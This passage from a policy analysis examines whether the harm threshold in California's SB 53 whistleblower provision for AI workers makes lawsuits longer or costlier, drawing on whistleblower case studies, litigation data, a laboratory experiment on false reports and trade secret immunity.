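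A harm element therefore hurts workers with small claims the most. A senior researcher who loses millions of dollars in company shares may still find a lawyer, at least if a court would count the shares. Gitau and colleagues say it is unsettled whether courts would count shares that an employee has not yet fully earned. A junior tester with the same evidence would have more difficulty finding a lawyer, because her lost salary is too small to pay for the experts.

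## What case records show about time, cost and outcomes

By early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on SB 53's danger provision, and nobody seems to have filed a public complaint under it. The provision was only eleven months old, and workers can take a long time to sue. Devin Kim, for example, sued xAI almost nine months after it fired him. His lawsuit is the closest thing to a test case, but it relies on older California law. It seeks unspecified damages, according to Claims Journal. Other disputes may have ended in private settlements or gone to arbitration, which usually leaves no public record.

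The first ruling on the provision may come from a request for temporary relief, because a worker can make one long before trial. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, an order granting that relief can last until an agency or court decides the case, and the company may still discipline or dismiss the worker for unrelated conduct. Until a court rules on the provision, evidence on whether a harm threshold makes lawsuits longer or more expensive has to come from older laws. None of the laws discussed below sets a minimum number of casualties, and most have no harm qualifier.

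### Why early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) is the most detailed study of why whistleblowers lose. Because published court opinions leave out most disputes, Moberly obtained OSHA's decisions on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and added rulings by the Labor Department's administrative law judges up to June 2006. He and his assistants recorded the reasons given in more than 700 decisions.

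Workers rarely won the cases that were decided. OSHA's investigators found for the worker in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%), and judges did so in six of 93. When settlements are included, 14% of the workers who complained to OSHA won or settled at that stage, as did 21% of those who went before a judge. Moberly could not tell whether these were good settlements, because the Labor Department would not release the amounts.

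The table shows the main reasons the department gave when it ruled for employers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the department gave several reasons in many decisions.

| Reason the worker lost | OSHA investigators (324 decisions) | Administrative law judges (83 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Filed the complaint too late | 19% | 34% |
| The law did not cover the employer | 15% | 29% |
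| The report was not about a listed kind of fraud or violation | 18% | 24% |
| The worker's belief was not reasonable | 6% | 14% |
| The employer's action was not serious enough to count as retaliation | 11% | 10% |
| The report did not contribute to the employer's action | 35% | 22% |
| The employer would have done the same anyway | 12% | 14% |

Sarbanes-Oxley has no harm qualifier, so these figures can't measure the effect of one, but they do show how much a statute's definitions can matter. The judges based only four of their 83 rulings for employers on causation alone. The other 79 rested at least partly on some other legal limit. The judges held hearings in only 26 of the 93 cases they decided. When causation was the only issue left, workers won five of nine cases.

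Disputes about the subject of a worker's report or the worker's belief account for at most 39% of employers' wins before the judges and at most 24% at OSHA. Missed deadlines account for nearly as many of the wins before the judges, and Congress could fix that problem without changing what workers may report. Many workers also lost because of where they worked, including ten whom judges turned away because they worked for a subsidiary (12% of the employers' wins). Those ten rulings are not evidence that the workers' concerns were too minor.

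Congress had set no minimum for the size of the harm, but judges in some cases disagreed about whether there was one. One judge ruled against a worker who had reported underpaid wages, partly because the problem lacked the "necessary magnitude" to suggest a fraud on shareholders. Another judge protected a report of fraud amounting to 0.0001% of the parent company's revenue. A third protected an American Airlines employee who had reported a colleague for using company time and materials to make sculptures for retiring coworkers.

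Moberly reports that the average OSHA investigation took 92 days in the 2003 fiscal year and 127 days in 2005. He doesn't say whether disputes about scope took longer than others. But the large share of cases that judges decided without a hearing fits the prediction that narrow definitions can end lawsuits early.

Airline workers won 9.8% of decided cases at OSHA, a higher rate than Sarbanes-Oxley complainants, even though Congress based the Sarbanes-Oxley protections on the aviation law. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since an investigator can check a missed inspection more easily than an accounting fraud. A harm qualifier can't explain it because neither law has one.

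### What happened when the test became looser

For years, many decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley required a worker's report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the kinds of fraud or violation listed in the act. This requirement resembles the word "specific" in "substantial and specific danger" because both call for definiteness. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board abandoned the requirement in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011).

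Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer reported that colleagues at Parexel, a company that runs drug trials, were falsifying trial records. According to the National Law Review, OSHA dismissed their complaints, and an administrative law judge then dismissed the case because they had not adequately described a protected report. The Labor Department's full review board reversed the judge's decision in May 2011. The case numbers date from 2007, so the two women spent about four years establishing that their case could go ahead, and the department had still not heard the evidence on why they lost their jobs.

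Whistleblowers Blog's *Sylvester wins at ARB in a victory for all whistleblowers* reports that the board also rejected the idea that a violation must be "material" before a worker can reasonably believe it has happened. In securities law, "material" excludes matters too minor to interest a reasonable investor, so the ruling came close to removing a harm qualifier. But size still mattered in court five years later, when the appeals court in *Beacom* found Oracle's missed projections too small for a reasonable employee to suspect fraud.

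The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained OSHA's figures up to 20 May 2011, five days before the *Sylvester* ruling, which makes them a good baseline for measuring what the ruling changed. By then OSHA had found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, a success rate of 1.7%. There seems to be no equally clear figure for the years after the ruling. Moberly later put the rate at 1.8% for roughly the law's first decade, but that count includes only a few months after *Sylvester*.

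Even a good later figure would be hard to interpret, because other changes to the law came at about the same time as *Sylvester*. The Employment Law Group, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, predicted that the decision would let many more claims survive motions to dismiss. But it also noted that in 2010 Congress had given workers more time to file, extended the law to more employers, confirmed the right to a jury and exempted these claims from forced arbitration. Late filing and uncovered employers were the two most common reasons judges gave for rejecting claims in Moberly's study. If workers won more often after 2011, the 2010 changes could explain the improvement even if the looser test had no effect.

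One lawsuit shows more directly how the test could affect the length of a case. Jeffrey Wiest, an accountant at Tyco Electronics who had questioned the cost of lavish company events, sued in 2010. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case in July 2011. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the judge declined to follow *Sylvester* that November and kept the stricter test. In 2013 an appeals court sided with the board and revived the claim. Wiest lost in 2016 because he could not show that his reports had contributed to his firing.

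The strict test had ended Wiest's case in about a year. Under the looser test, it lasted more than five years, including nearly two spent arguing about which test applied, and he still lost. This fits the warning from lawyers at Haynes Boone that lenient standards would bring longer lawsuits. But it is only one case, and the disputed wording concerned the link to fraud, not the amount of harm.

### State courts, where causation was the bigger obstacle

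If narrow definitions were the main reason whistleblowers lose, workers should do much better under more general laws. In *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (2013), Modesitt expected to find this in state courts. She searched a commercial database for opinions from the first quarter of 2012 and found 34 that addressed the substance of a whistleblower's claim.

Only three of the 34 workers, or 9%, won at a trial or administrative hearing. In another five cases, the worker survived an early motion, but the final outcome was unknown. Employers won 17 cases at summary judgment or its equivalent, five on motions to dismiss and four after a trial or hearing. Appeals courts later reversed five of these 26 decisions.

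Causation was the most common problem, at issue in 15 of the opinions. In 13 of those, the trial judge had ruled against the worker on causation, always at summary judgment. Modesitt thinks the judge in six of those 13 cases decided factual questions that belonged to a jury. She found only a few cases in which a court had read the protection itself too narrowly.

Broadening the law's scope may therefore improve workers' chances less than expected. If a legislature removes a harm qualifier, some workers who would have lost because the danger was too small may instead lose later, after spending more money, because they can't prove that their report led to their dismissal. This is less of a concern in California today. Most courts in Modesitt's study made workers show that the employer's explanation was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court abandoned that approach in Wallen Lawson's case.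 An AI worker in California can now prove causation more easily, so more of the dispute is likely to be about whether the report was protected.

The disputes over scope in Modesitt's sample concerned matters such as a worker's intent and job duties, not how much harm the worker feared. In Nevada, a mining company employee told an environmental regulator that construction of a tank had begun, without knowing that this was illegal. The state's highest court held that he was not protected because he had not meant to expose anything. In Illinois, an appeals court rejected a claim under judge-made law because the worker's own job was to make sure her employer complied with the rules. That reasoning would deny protection to AI safety researchers, whose job is to find the problems they report. SB 53 avoids this by protecting mainly those employees.

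Modesitt warns that she can't tell whether her sample of 34 opinions is representative. Of these, 28 came from appeals courts, which hear an unusual selection of cases, and the sample leaves out settlements. Her article cites an earlier study of California jury verdicts in which whistleblowers won 63% of the time. The gap between 9% and 63% is so large partly because the California study counted only cases that reached a jury, after judges had dismissed weaker claims and the parties had settled others.

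A worker can also win at trial and still have to argue about their belief on appeal. HRD's *California court expands whistleblower shield when workers misread pay laws* describes a Green Thumb worker who took his concerns about pay to human resources and lost his job the next day. He had misunderstood the law. A jury found for him, but the trial judge had to be ordered by an appeals court to reinstate the full verdict. The dispute over whether he was protected continued after the trial even though his case raised no question about the size of a harm.

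### How long Teresa Chambers waited

The Chambers case, the best-known dispute over the words "substantial and specific danger", lasted six and a half years. The Interior Department dismissed Chambers in July 2004, and the Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the decision. In February 2008 the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the board had used the wrong test for her warnings. The board ruled against her again in 2009. In 2010 the court held that her statements about the parkway were protected, and in January 2011 the board ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay.

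The harm qualifier caused a good part of this delay. For about two years, between the court's two rulings, the main dispute was whether her warnings met the danger test. The cause of the delay before 2008 is less clear, since the department had brought several charges against her and some had nothing to do with public danger. The board's mistake also came from confusing two parts of the statute, and a clearer text might have prevented it even with the qualifier in place.

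Chambers eventually won, which she probably couldn't have done under a law that protects only reports of violations. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) discusses two workers, in Georgia and Ohio, whose employers fired them for raising health and safety concerns. Both lost because the conduct they reported was not illegal. The Georgia worker, like Chambers, had complained about understaffing, and the court found no state law against it. A "substantial and specific danger" provision might have given both workers a chance of winning, but it might also have made their lawsuits longer.

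Chambers would probably have lost quickly under a threshold like SB 53's. Having two officers patrol a road that needed four could lead to fatal crashes, but it would be very unlikely to cause a single crash with more than 50 casualties. Duration is therefore a difficult way to judge a whistleblower law, because the least protective standard would have produced the shortest case.

There seems to be no published breakdown of how often federal employees lose whistleblower cases because the danger they reported was too slight, too unlikely or too vague. An overall percentage of cases lost because the disclosure was not protected would not isolate the effect of the harm threshold, since the Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of law-breaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste and abuse of authority. A researcher would have to separate the failed danger claims from the rest and then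 check why each one failed.

Another qualifier, "gross mismanagement", caused a similar delay for the Department of Veterans Affairs fellow who reported a faulty AI tool. He waited more than five years for a ruling that his case could go ahead.

### Lawsuits that lasted years over other questions

Some of the longest whistleblower cases had little or nothing to do with how serious a harm was. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling air marshals' assignments on long flights during a hijacking alert. The Transportation Security Administration fired him in April 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information. When his case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, the justices had to decide whether a law had "specifically prohibited" the disclosure, not how dangerous the cancellations were. In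 January 2015 they ruled that an agency's own regulation did not count as a law for this purpose.

Trevor Murray's case has lasted even longer. UBS fired him in February 2012, and he won his jury verdict in 2017. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2024, but in February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court found a different fault in the trial judge's jury instructions and ordered a new trial.

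The table compares these cases with others described earlier. Each end date is the date of the ruling named, and several cases continued after that ruling.

| Worker | Dismissal | Ruling | Main dispute | Did the size, likelihood or definiteness of the harm matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Chambers | 2004 | 2011 | Were her warnings about a substantial and specific danger? | Yes |
| Veterans Affairs fellow | 2021 | 2026 | Did he report gross mismanagement? | Yes, under another qualifier |
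| Oracle employee (*Beacom*) | 2012 | 2016 | Was his suspicion of fraud reasonable? | Yes, although the law has no qualifier |
| Robert MacLean | 2006 | 2015 | Had a law prohibited his disclosure? | No |
| Trevor Murray | 2012 | 2025 | What must a worker prove about causation? | No |
| Cody Ziparo | 2016 | 2025 | Is sincere belief enough, and what caused his dismissal? | No |
| Daniel Monohon | 2012 | 2021 | Is sincere belief enough? | No |

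The last two workers sued under the railway law, which has no harm threshold, but each still spent about nine years in dispute, partly over the belief standard. A law without a harm threshold can therefore still contain an ambiguity that takes years to resolve. Congress could have prevented the dispute over the belief standard by adding a few words to the law.

The cases in this table in which harm mattered were shorter than the others, but that is not good evidence that harm qualifiers speed up litigation. The cases in the table are well known because they were appealed, and most lawsuits never are. They show only that a dispute over any important undefined term can take years.

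### New York and Britain before and after reform

New York's 2022 amendment removed the requirement that workers who report law-breaking also show a substantial and specific danger. If that requirement made lawsuits longer, cases about violations should have become shorter after the change.

Nobody seems to have published a count of filings, dismissals or durations under section 740 for the years before and after the change. Such numbers would be hard to interpret, because the same amendment also doubled the time to sue from one year to two, protected former employees and independent contractors, gave workers a right to a jury trial and allowed punitive damages in some cases. Each of these changes could increase the number of lawsuits, and punitive damages could also make employers fight harder or settle sooner. The courts were also still dealing with delays from the pandemic.

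The effect of Britain's 2013 reform is similarly hard to judge from claim numbers. The public-interest test came into force in late June, and about a month later the government began charging people to bring employment claims, with fees of up to £1,200 for a claim that went to a hearing. Claims of all kinds fell by roughly two-thirds and stayed low until the Supreme Court abolished the fees in 2017. A drop in whistleblowing claims during those years would therefore be very weak evidence of the new test's effect.

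The *Chesterton* case is better evidence of how the words "in the public interest" burdened the first people to litigate them. Mr Nurmohamed lost his job at the estate agency in 2013 and won before the employment tribunal. His employer appealed twice, largely over what the new phrase meant, and the Court of Appeal did not rule until July 2017. Later workers could rely on that ruling without litigating the question themselves. But the test does not require a minimum amount of harm, so even this case is only indirect evidence of how harm thresholds affect litigation.

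### What a case costs

Good data on the cost of whistleblower lawsuits is scarce. Most cases settle or end without a trial, and the parties usually don't disclose their legal bills. Many published estimates come from law firms, which see only their own clients' cases and have an interest in attracting new clients.

Court orders on fees are more reliable, because when a worker wins under a law that makes the employer pay her legal costs, the court has to decide how much is reasonable. The trial court in Murray's case awarded him about $900,000 in damages and nearly $1.8 million for his lawyers' fees and expenses. The appeals court later overturned the verdict behind both awards, but the fee award still gives an idea of what it cost to take a complicated case through a jury trial. It does not include UBS's costs or those of the later appeals.

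Murray's lawyers spent that money under a statute with no harm qualifier, so we can't tell from the figure how much an argument about 50 casualties would add. If such an argument required two experts and cost the worker an extra $150,000, the addition would equal about 8% of Murray's legal bill, but it would more than double the cost for a worker whose case would otherwise end at summary judgment after $100,000 of work.

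Fee awards are a biased sample because they go mainly to workers who won. They leave out a worker who spent $60,000 before a judge found her fears too speculative, or one whose lawyer declined the case.

### What would measure the effect properly

The ideal study would compare two groups of similar workers who had similar evidence and faced the same rules on causation, deadlines and remedies. Only one group would have to show that the harm they feared was large or likely enough. No study comes close to this, but researchers could make better use of existing records.

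The Whistleblower Protection Act may be the best place to start, because it applies a harm threshold to some reports and not others. Federal employees must show a substantial and specific danger if they report a danger that breaks no law, but not if they report a violation of law. Both kinds of case go before the same board and face the same causation test. A researcher could follow a random sample of cases from the date of filing, record what each worker had reported, and measure how long the parties spent on each issue.

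This comparison would be imperfect because many workers describe the same report both as a violation and as a danger, and reports of danger may involve more complicated facts. The researcher could partly address these problems by comparing cases from the same agency about similar subjects, such as those of a nurse who reported a breach of a staffing rule and a nurse who reported dangerous staffing where no rule applied.

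Researchers could also use a change in state law. If California lowered SB 53's threshold and changed nothing else, they could compare cases before and after, then subtract any change over the same period in a state that kept its law the same. This would remove the effect of a national recession or a general backlog in the courts.

In either study, the researchers would need to count every claim, including those that settled or ended early. They should report the time to each stage separately, since an overall average can mislead, and interview employment lawyers about the people they declined to represent. For costs, they could use the detailed bills that lawyers submit when they ask a court for fees. These often list the hours spent on each task, so researchers could estimate how much of the work concerned the harm.

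A study would also need many cases. Suppose the typical lawsuit lasts two years, with a standard deviation of 18 months (a measure of how widely cases vary), and a harm qualifier adds six months. A simple comparison would need about 140 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the qualifier added only three months, the comparison would need more than 560 cases in each group.

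SB 53 is unlikely to produce many lawsuits soon, because few people can make the reports it protects and most of them will never sue their employers. For many years, researchers will probably have to rely on federal employees' cases to measure the effect of a harm qualifier.

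## Whether broader protection brings false reports and leaks of trade secrets

A harm qualifier might be worth having even if it made lawsuits longer, provided it kept out false reports and protected trade secrets. Employers have argued for narrow laws on both grounds, though mostly in disputes over older statutes. Bullock and Arnold write that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had met no substantial resistance from industry as of June 2025.

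### The employers' case

Before New York broadened its whistleblower law in 2022, the Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, opposed a bill in *S.4813-A* that would have protected workers who reasonably believed their employer had broken the law, even if they were mistaken. In a memo on a similar bill, the Business Council predicted legal action "every time an employee wants the court to judge" whether a belief was reasonable. In *A.2139 (Benedetto) / S.1517 (Klein)*, it wanted "a firm standard" and preferred to protect only reports of actual illegality.

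New York adopted the reasonable-belief standard anyway (law firm Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021). There are no published figures on whether the predicted lawsuits followed. Workers could already sue under the old law and have a court decide whether the violation was real. The new standard improves their chance of winning, which probably encourages some of them to sue.

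The worry for AI companies is that technical disagreements will become legal claims. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a guide for employers, warns of complaints about "safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns" under the federal bill. The bill already requires most reports of lawful conduct to concern a substantial and specific danger, but the firm evidently doesn't expect this requirement to keep such complaints out. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" is not "a novel or unusually expansive standard".

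Another fear is that poor performers will report something to make themselves hard to dismiss. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) collects several statements of this fear. A 1996 study of New York City's government described employees who file claims "in order to keep their jobs as long as possible". In 2004 a practitioner told *USA Today* about workers who reported problems "to gain personal protection for marginal performance". The practitioner admitted that some of those reports had merit, so a worker with a selfish motive may still be telling the truth.

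According to LawAI, if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and obtain that competitor's model weights and training methods without legal risk. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

### A laboratory test of false reports

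Mechtenberg and colleagues tested the fear about poor performers with a game at the University of Hamburg. They report 648 participants, though their figures for the separate versions of the game add up to 656. Nearly all the participants were students. Each played one version for 30 rounds, in groups of four that changed every round. They earned about €21 on average.

In each round, an employer decided whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earned the employer 50 points and harmed a third party who made no decisions. An employee decided whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate if the employer misbehaved, and whether to ask if the employer did not. The prosecutor knew only whether the employee had reported. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points. On average, half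 of the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so the employer gained by dismissing them.

One version gave employees no protection from dismissal, another protected them whenever they made a report, and a third protected them only if an investigation confirmed the report. The table combines the main results with misbehaviour rates from Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the study.

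| Result | No protection | Any report protects | Only a proven report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehaviour reported by less productive employees | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Real misbehaviour reported by more productive employees | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| False reports by less productive employees when the employer was innocent | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False reports by more productive employees when the employer was innocent | 14% | 38% | 5% |
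| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Misbehaviour by employers with a less productive employee | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour by employers with a more productive employee | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protecting every report made employees more willing to report real misbehaviour, but it increased false reports much more. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports. As a result, 38% of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29% when employees had no protection, and employers did not behave significantly better.

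The prosecutors had some reason to be cautious. They lost 20 points for investigating an innocent employer, while ignoring a guilty one left them 10 points worse off than investigating. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, a prosecutor who cares only about points should investigate when 10*p* > 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection, just enough to justify investigating them, but only 58% when any report gave protection.

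False reports do not fully explain the prosecutors' behaviour. In another version of the experiment, an employee gained protection if the prosecutor investigated the report, whatever the investigation found. In that version, 54% of reports were true, compared with 76% when protection required proof, yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a report is when they know the employee is protected.

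The researchers also changed the game so that a replacement was no more productive than the weaker employees, which gave employers less reason to dismiss weaker employees. Protecting every report still raised false reports, from 6% to 61% among weaker employees and from 5% to 48% among the others. This time protection did reduce misbehaviour, but the reduction was statistically significant only among employers with a weaker employee.

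In the 2017 version of their study, Mechtenberg and colleagues called protection for any report "belief-based" and protection for proven reports "fact-based", and concluded that fact-based protection worked better. By 2020 they had dropped that conclusion and wrote that they were not recommending fact-based protection as policy. In the game, an investigation settles the facts at once, whereas a real worker may wait years. They cite a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour.

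### What the game can say about AI companies

Employees who made false reports in the game knew their employer had done nothing wrong, so the "belief-based" version protected people who did not believe their own reports. A real law that requires good faith or reasonable belief does not protect a worker if the court finds that they lied. Mechtenberg and colleagues assumed that false reports would look reasonable enough to pass the test. That may sometimes happen in AI, where a judge would struggle to tell an invented worry about a model's abilities from a sincere one. But the game included no honest mistakes, which the reasonable-belief standard is meant to protect.

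Participants in the game also faced no penalty for lying. A real employee who makes a false accusation risks her reputation and perhaps a large legal bill, so the researchers expect fewer false reports outside the laboratory. Protection in the game was also absolute, whereas a Californian employer can still dismiss a poor performer who has made a report if it proves that it would have done so anyway. A record of bad reviews from before the report would help it prove this.

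The game provides no direct evidence about harm qualifiers, because all misbehaviour in it was equally serious and broke a fictitious law. Its most useful lesson for AI may be that if officials come to assume most reports are worthless, they may ignore the true ones too. A law could then encourage more reports but do little to reduce danger.

### Why complaint records do not settle the matter

Records from real workplaces are a poor guide to how often employees make false or trivial reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. But those cases were complaints of retaliation, and OSHA can dismiss one because the worker filed late or the employer had another reason for acting against the worker, even if the worker's original warning was accurate.

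To measure false reports, a researcher would need to know what happened in each workplace, including the misconduct that nobody uncovered. Railways would be a good place to look for trivial reports. Since 2021, sincere belief has been enough to protect a report of a railway hazard in the Second and Eighth Circuits. If this standard encourages trivial reports, the number reaching railway managers should have risen more there than elsewhere after the rulings. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

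### An immunity that depends on law-breaking

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing trade secrets, such as test results or training methods. The immunity applies only if the worker discloses them in confidence to an official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

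According to Common Dreams (2016), a worker may also include a trade secret in a lawsuit if she files it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. If they don't, they cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees when they sue over a disclosure that the immunity does not cover.

The act works reasonably well for reports of law-breaking, since the worker only has to suspect a violation, but poorly for reports of dangers that are legal. Suppose a researcher gives the Attorney General test results showing that her company's new model can help make a pathogen. If releasing the model is legal, SB 53 may stop the company from firing her, but the federal immunity does not cover her disclosure of the test results. She could argue that suing her over the disclosure is itself retaliation, but she would have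 to do so as a defendant, and California may not be able to block a claim under federal law.

The word "solely" could be a problem even if she also suspects a violation. If her report complains about a misleading public statement and also warns of a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that she had more than one purpose.

A harm qualifier does not close this gap, because the immunity covers a failure to publish a legally required transparency report but not a danger to millions of people that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar companies from using contracts to waive its protections, but a company can sue over trade secrets without relying on a contract. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, while still forbidding public disclosure. This seems the most direct solution, and Congress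 could adopt it with or without a new whistleblower law.

Pepper Hamilton (2019), a law firm that represents employers, describes a different problem with the immunity, in which an employee takes files containing trade secrets, refuses to return them, and invokes the act. The immunity applies to disclosing a secret, and it is less clear whether it also excuses taking the files. An AI worker can reduce this risk by telling officials what she saw and which documents to request, instead of taking files.

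Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the danger to their trade secrets. They found few cases in which a whistleblower harmed a company by revealing trade secrets, and in those cases the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. At Theranos, for example, employees revealed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. This is weak evidence about AI, because Wilson and colleagues did not publish a systematic count and a company may keep quiet about a leak. Their stronger point is that a worker can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the company built the model. They also cite the federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals, which requires employers to share even trade secrets with people who investigate accidents or audit safety, but allows confidentiality agreements.

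### Limiting who may receive the report

LawAI suggests a way to protect trade secrets without a high harm threshold. A law could protect workers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. If companies worried about leaks, the legislature could limit protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline that handles information securely. LawAI suggests choosing an agency that already has experience with sensitive information about AI.

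This would protect the researcher worried about pathogens without letting her hand test results to a competitor. If legislators applied it literally, however, a worker who told only her manager would have no protection. The law should also protect internal reports, because they reveal nothing to outsiders and give the company a chance to fix the problem. The government office would hold secrets from several leading developers, which would make it a target for spies. It would need good security and staff who understood the reports.

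Workers also have to be willing to use a secure channel. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who thought that for urgent concerns "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach", but who would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. If reports to the official channel bring no action, limiting protection to that channel could push some workers towards the press, where a company has the least control over what they reveal.

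In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative published two different recommendations on whether the law should ever protect public disclosure. In their guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice is to protect it when a danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. They advise against this protection because it is "unprecedented in the US". Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would also protect a worker who reasonably believed that using those channels would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

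Disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected. Gitau and colleagues argue that without a provision covering public disclosure, a worker whose warnings bring no action must either stay silent or go public and lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while employees could still alert the public.

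Both papers overstate how unusual this would be. Teresa Chambers won her case under the Whistleblower Protection Act after speaking to the *Washington Post*, so American law already protects some federal employees who go public. The futility condition is a more serious problem, because AI workers seem to have so little confidence in officials that many could reasonably claim an official report would achieve nothing. The proposal also restricts technical detail only if it is classified. A legislature could protect an employee who announces that her company is ignoring a biological danger without protecting one who publishes the instructions the model produced.

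### Which limit suits which problem

A harm threshold protects employers poorly against employees who lie, because someone willing to invent a danger can invent one large enough to qualify, and the threshold gives her a reason to do so. A good-faith requirement denies her protection if the court can tell she is lying. A reasonable-belief requirement protects employers better against both lies and carelessness, because the court can also check her belief against the evidence she had.

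Technical disagreements are harder to deal with. Requiring a "substantial and specific danger" would exclude an employee who merely preferred a different test, but a casualty threshold would also exclude serious dangers that fell below it. Requiring a reasonable belief also helps, especially if the company has answered the employee's concern with good evidence. For reports made inside the company, a legislature could protect a list of safety subjects without setting a minimum level of harm.

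Restricting who can receive reports addresses the risk of leaked trade secrets much better than requiring a minimum level of harm. SB 53's harm threshold permits some of the disclosures that companies have most reason to fear, and excludes reports of minor faults that might contain no secrets.

A harm qualifier makes the most sense for reports to a government office that has too few experts to read every report. Even then, the office could accept all reasonable safety reports and handle the most serious ones first. If the legislature wants to limit what workers report, a "substantial and specific danger" standard would filter out minor complaints without requiring workers to estimate casualties.
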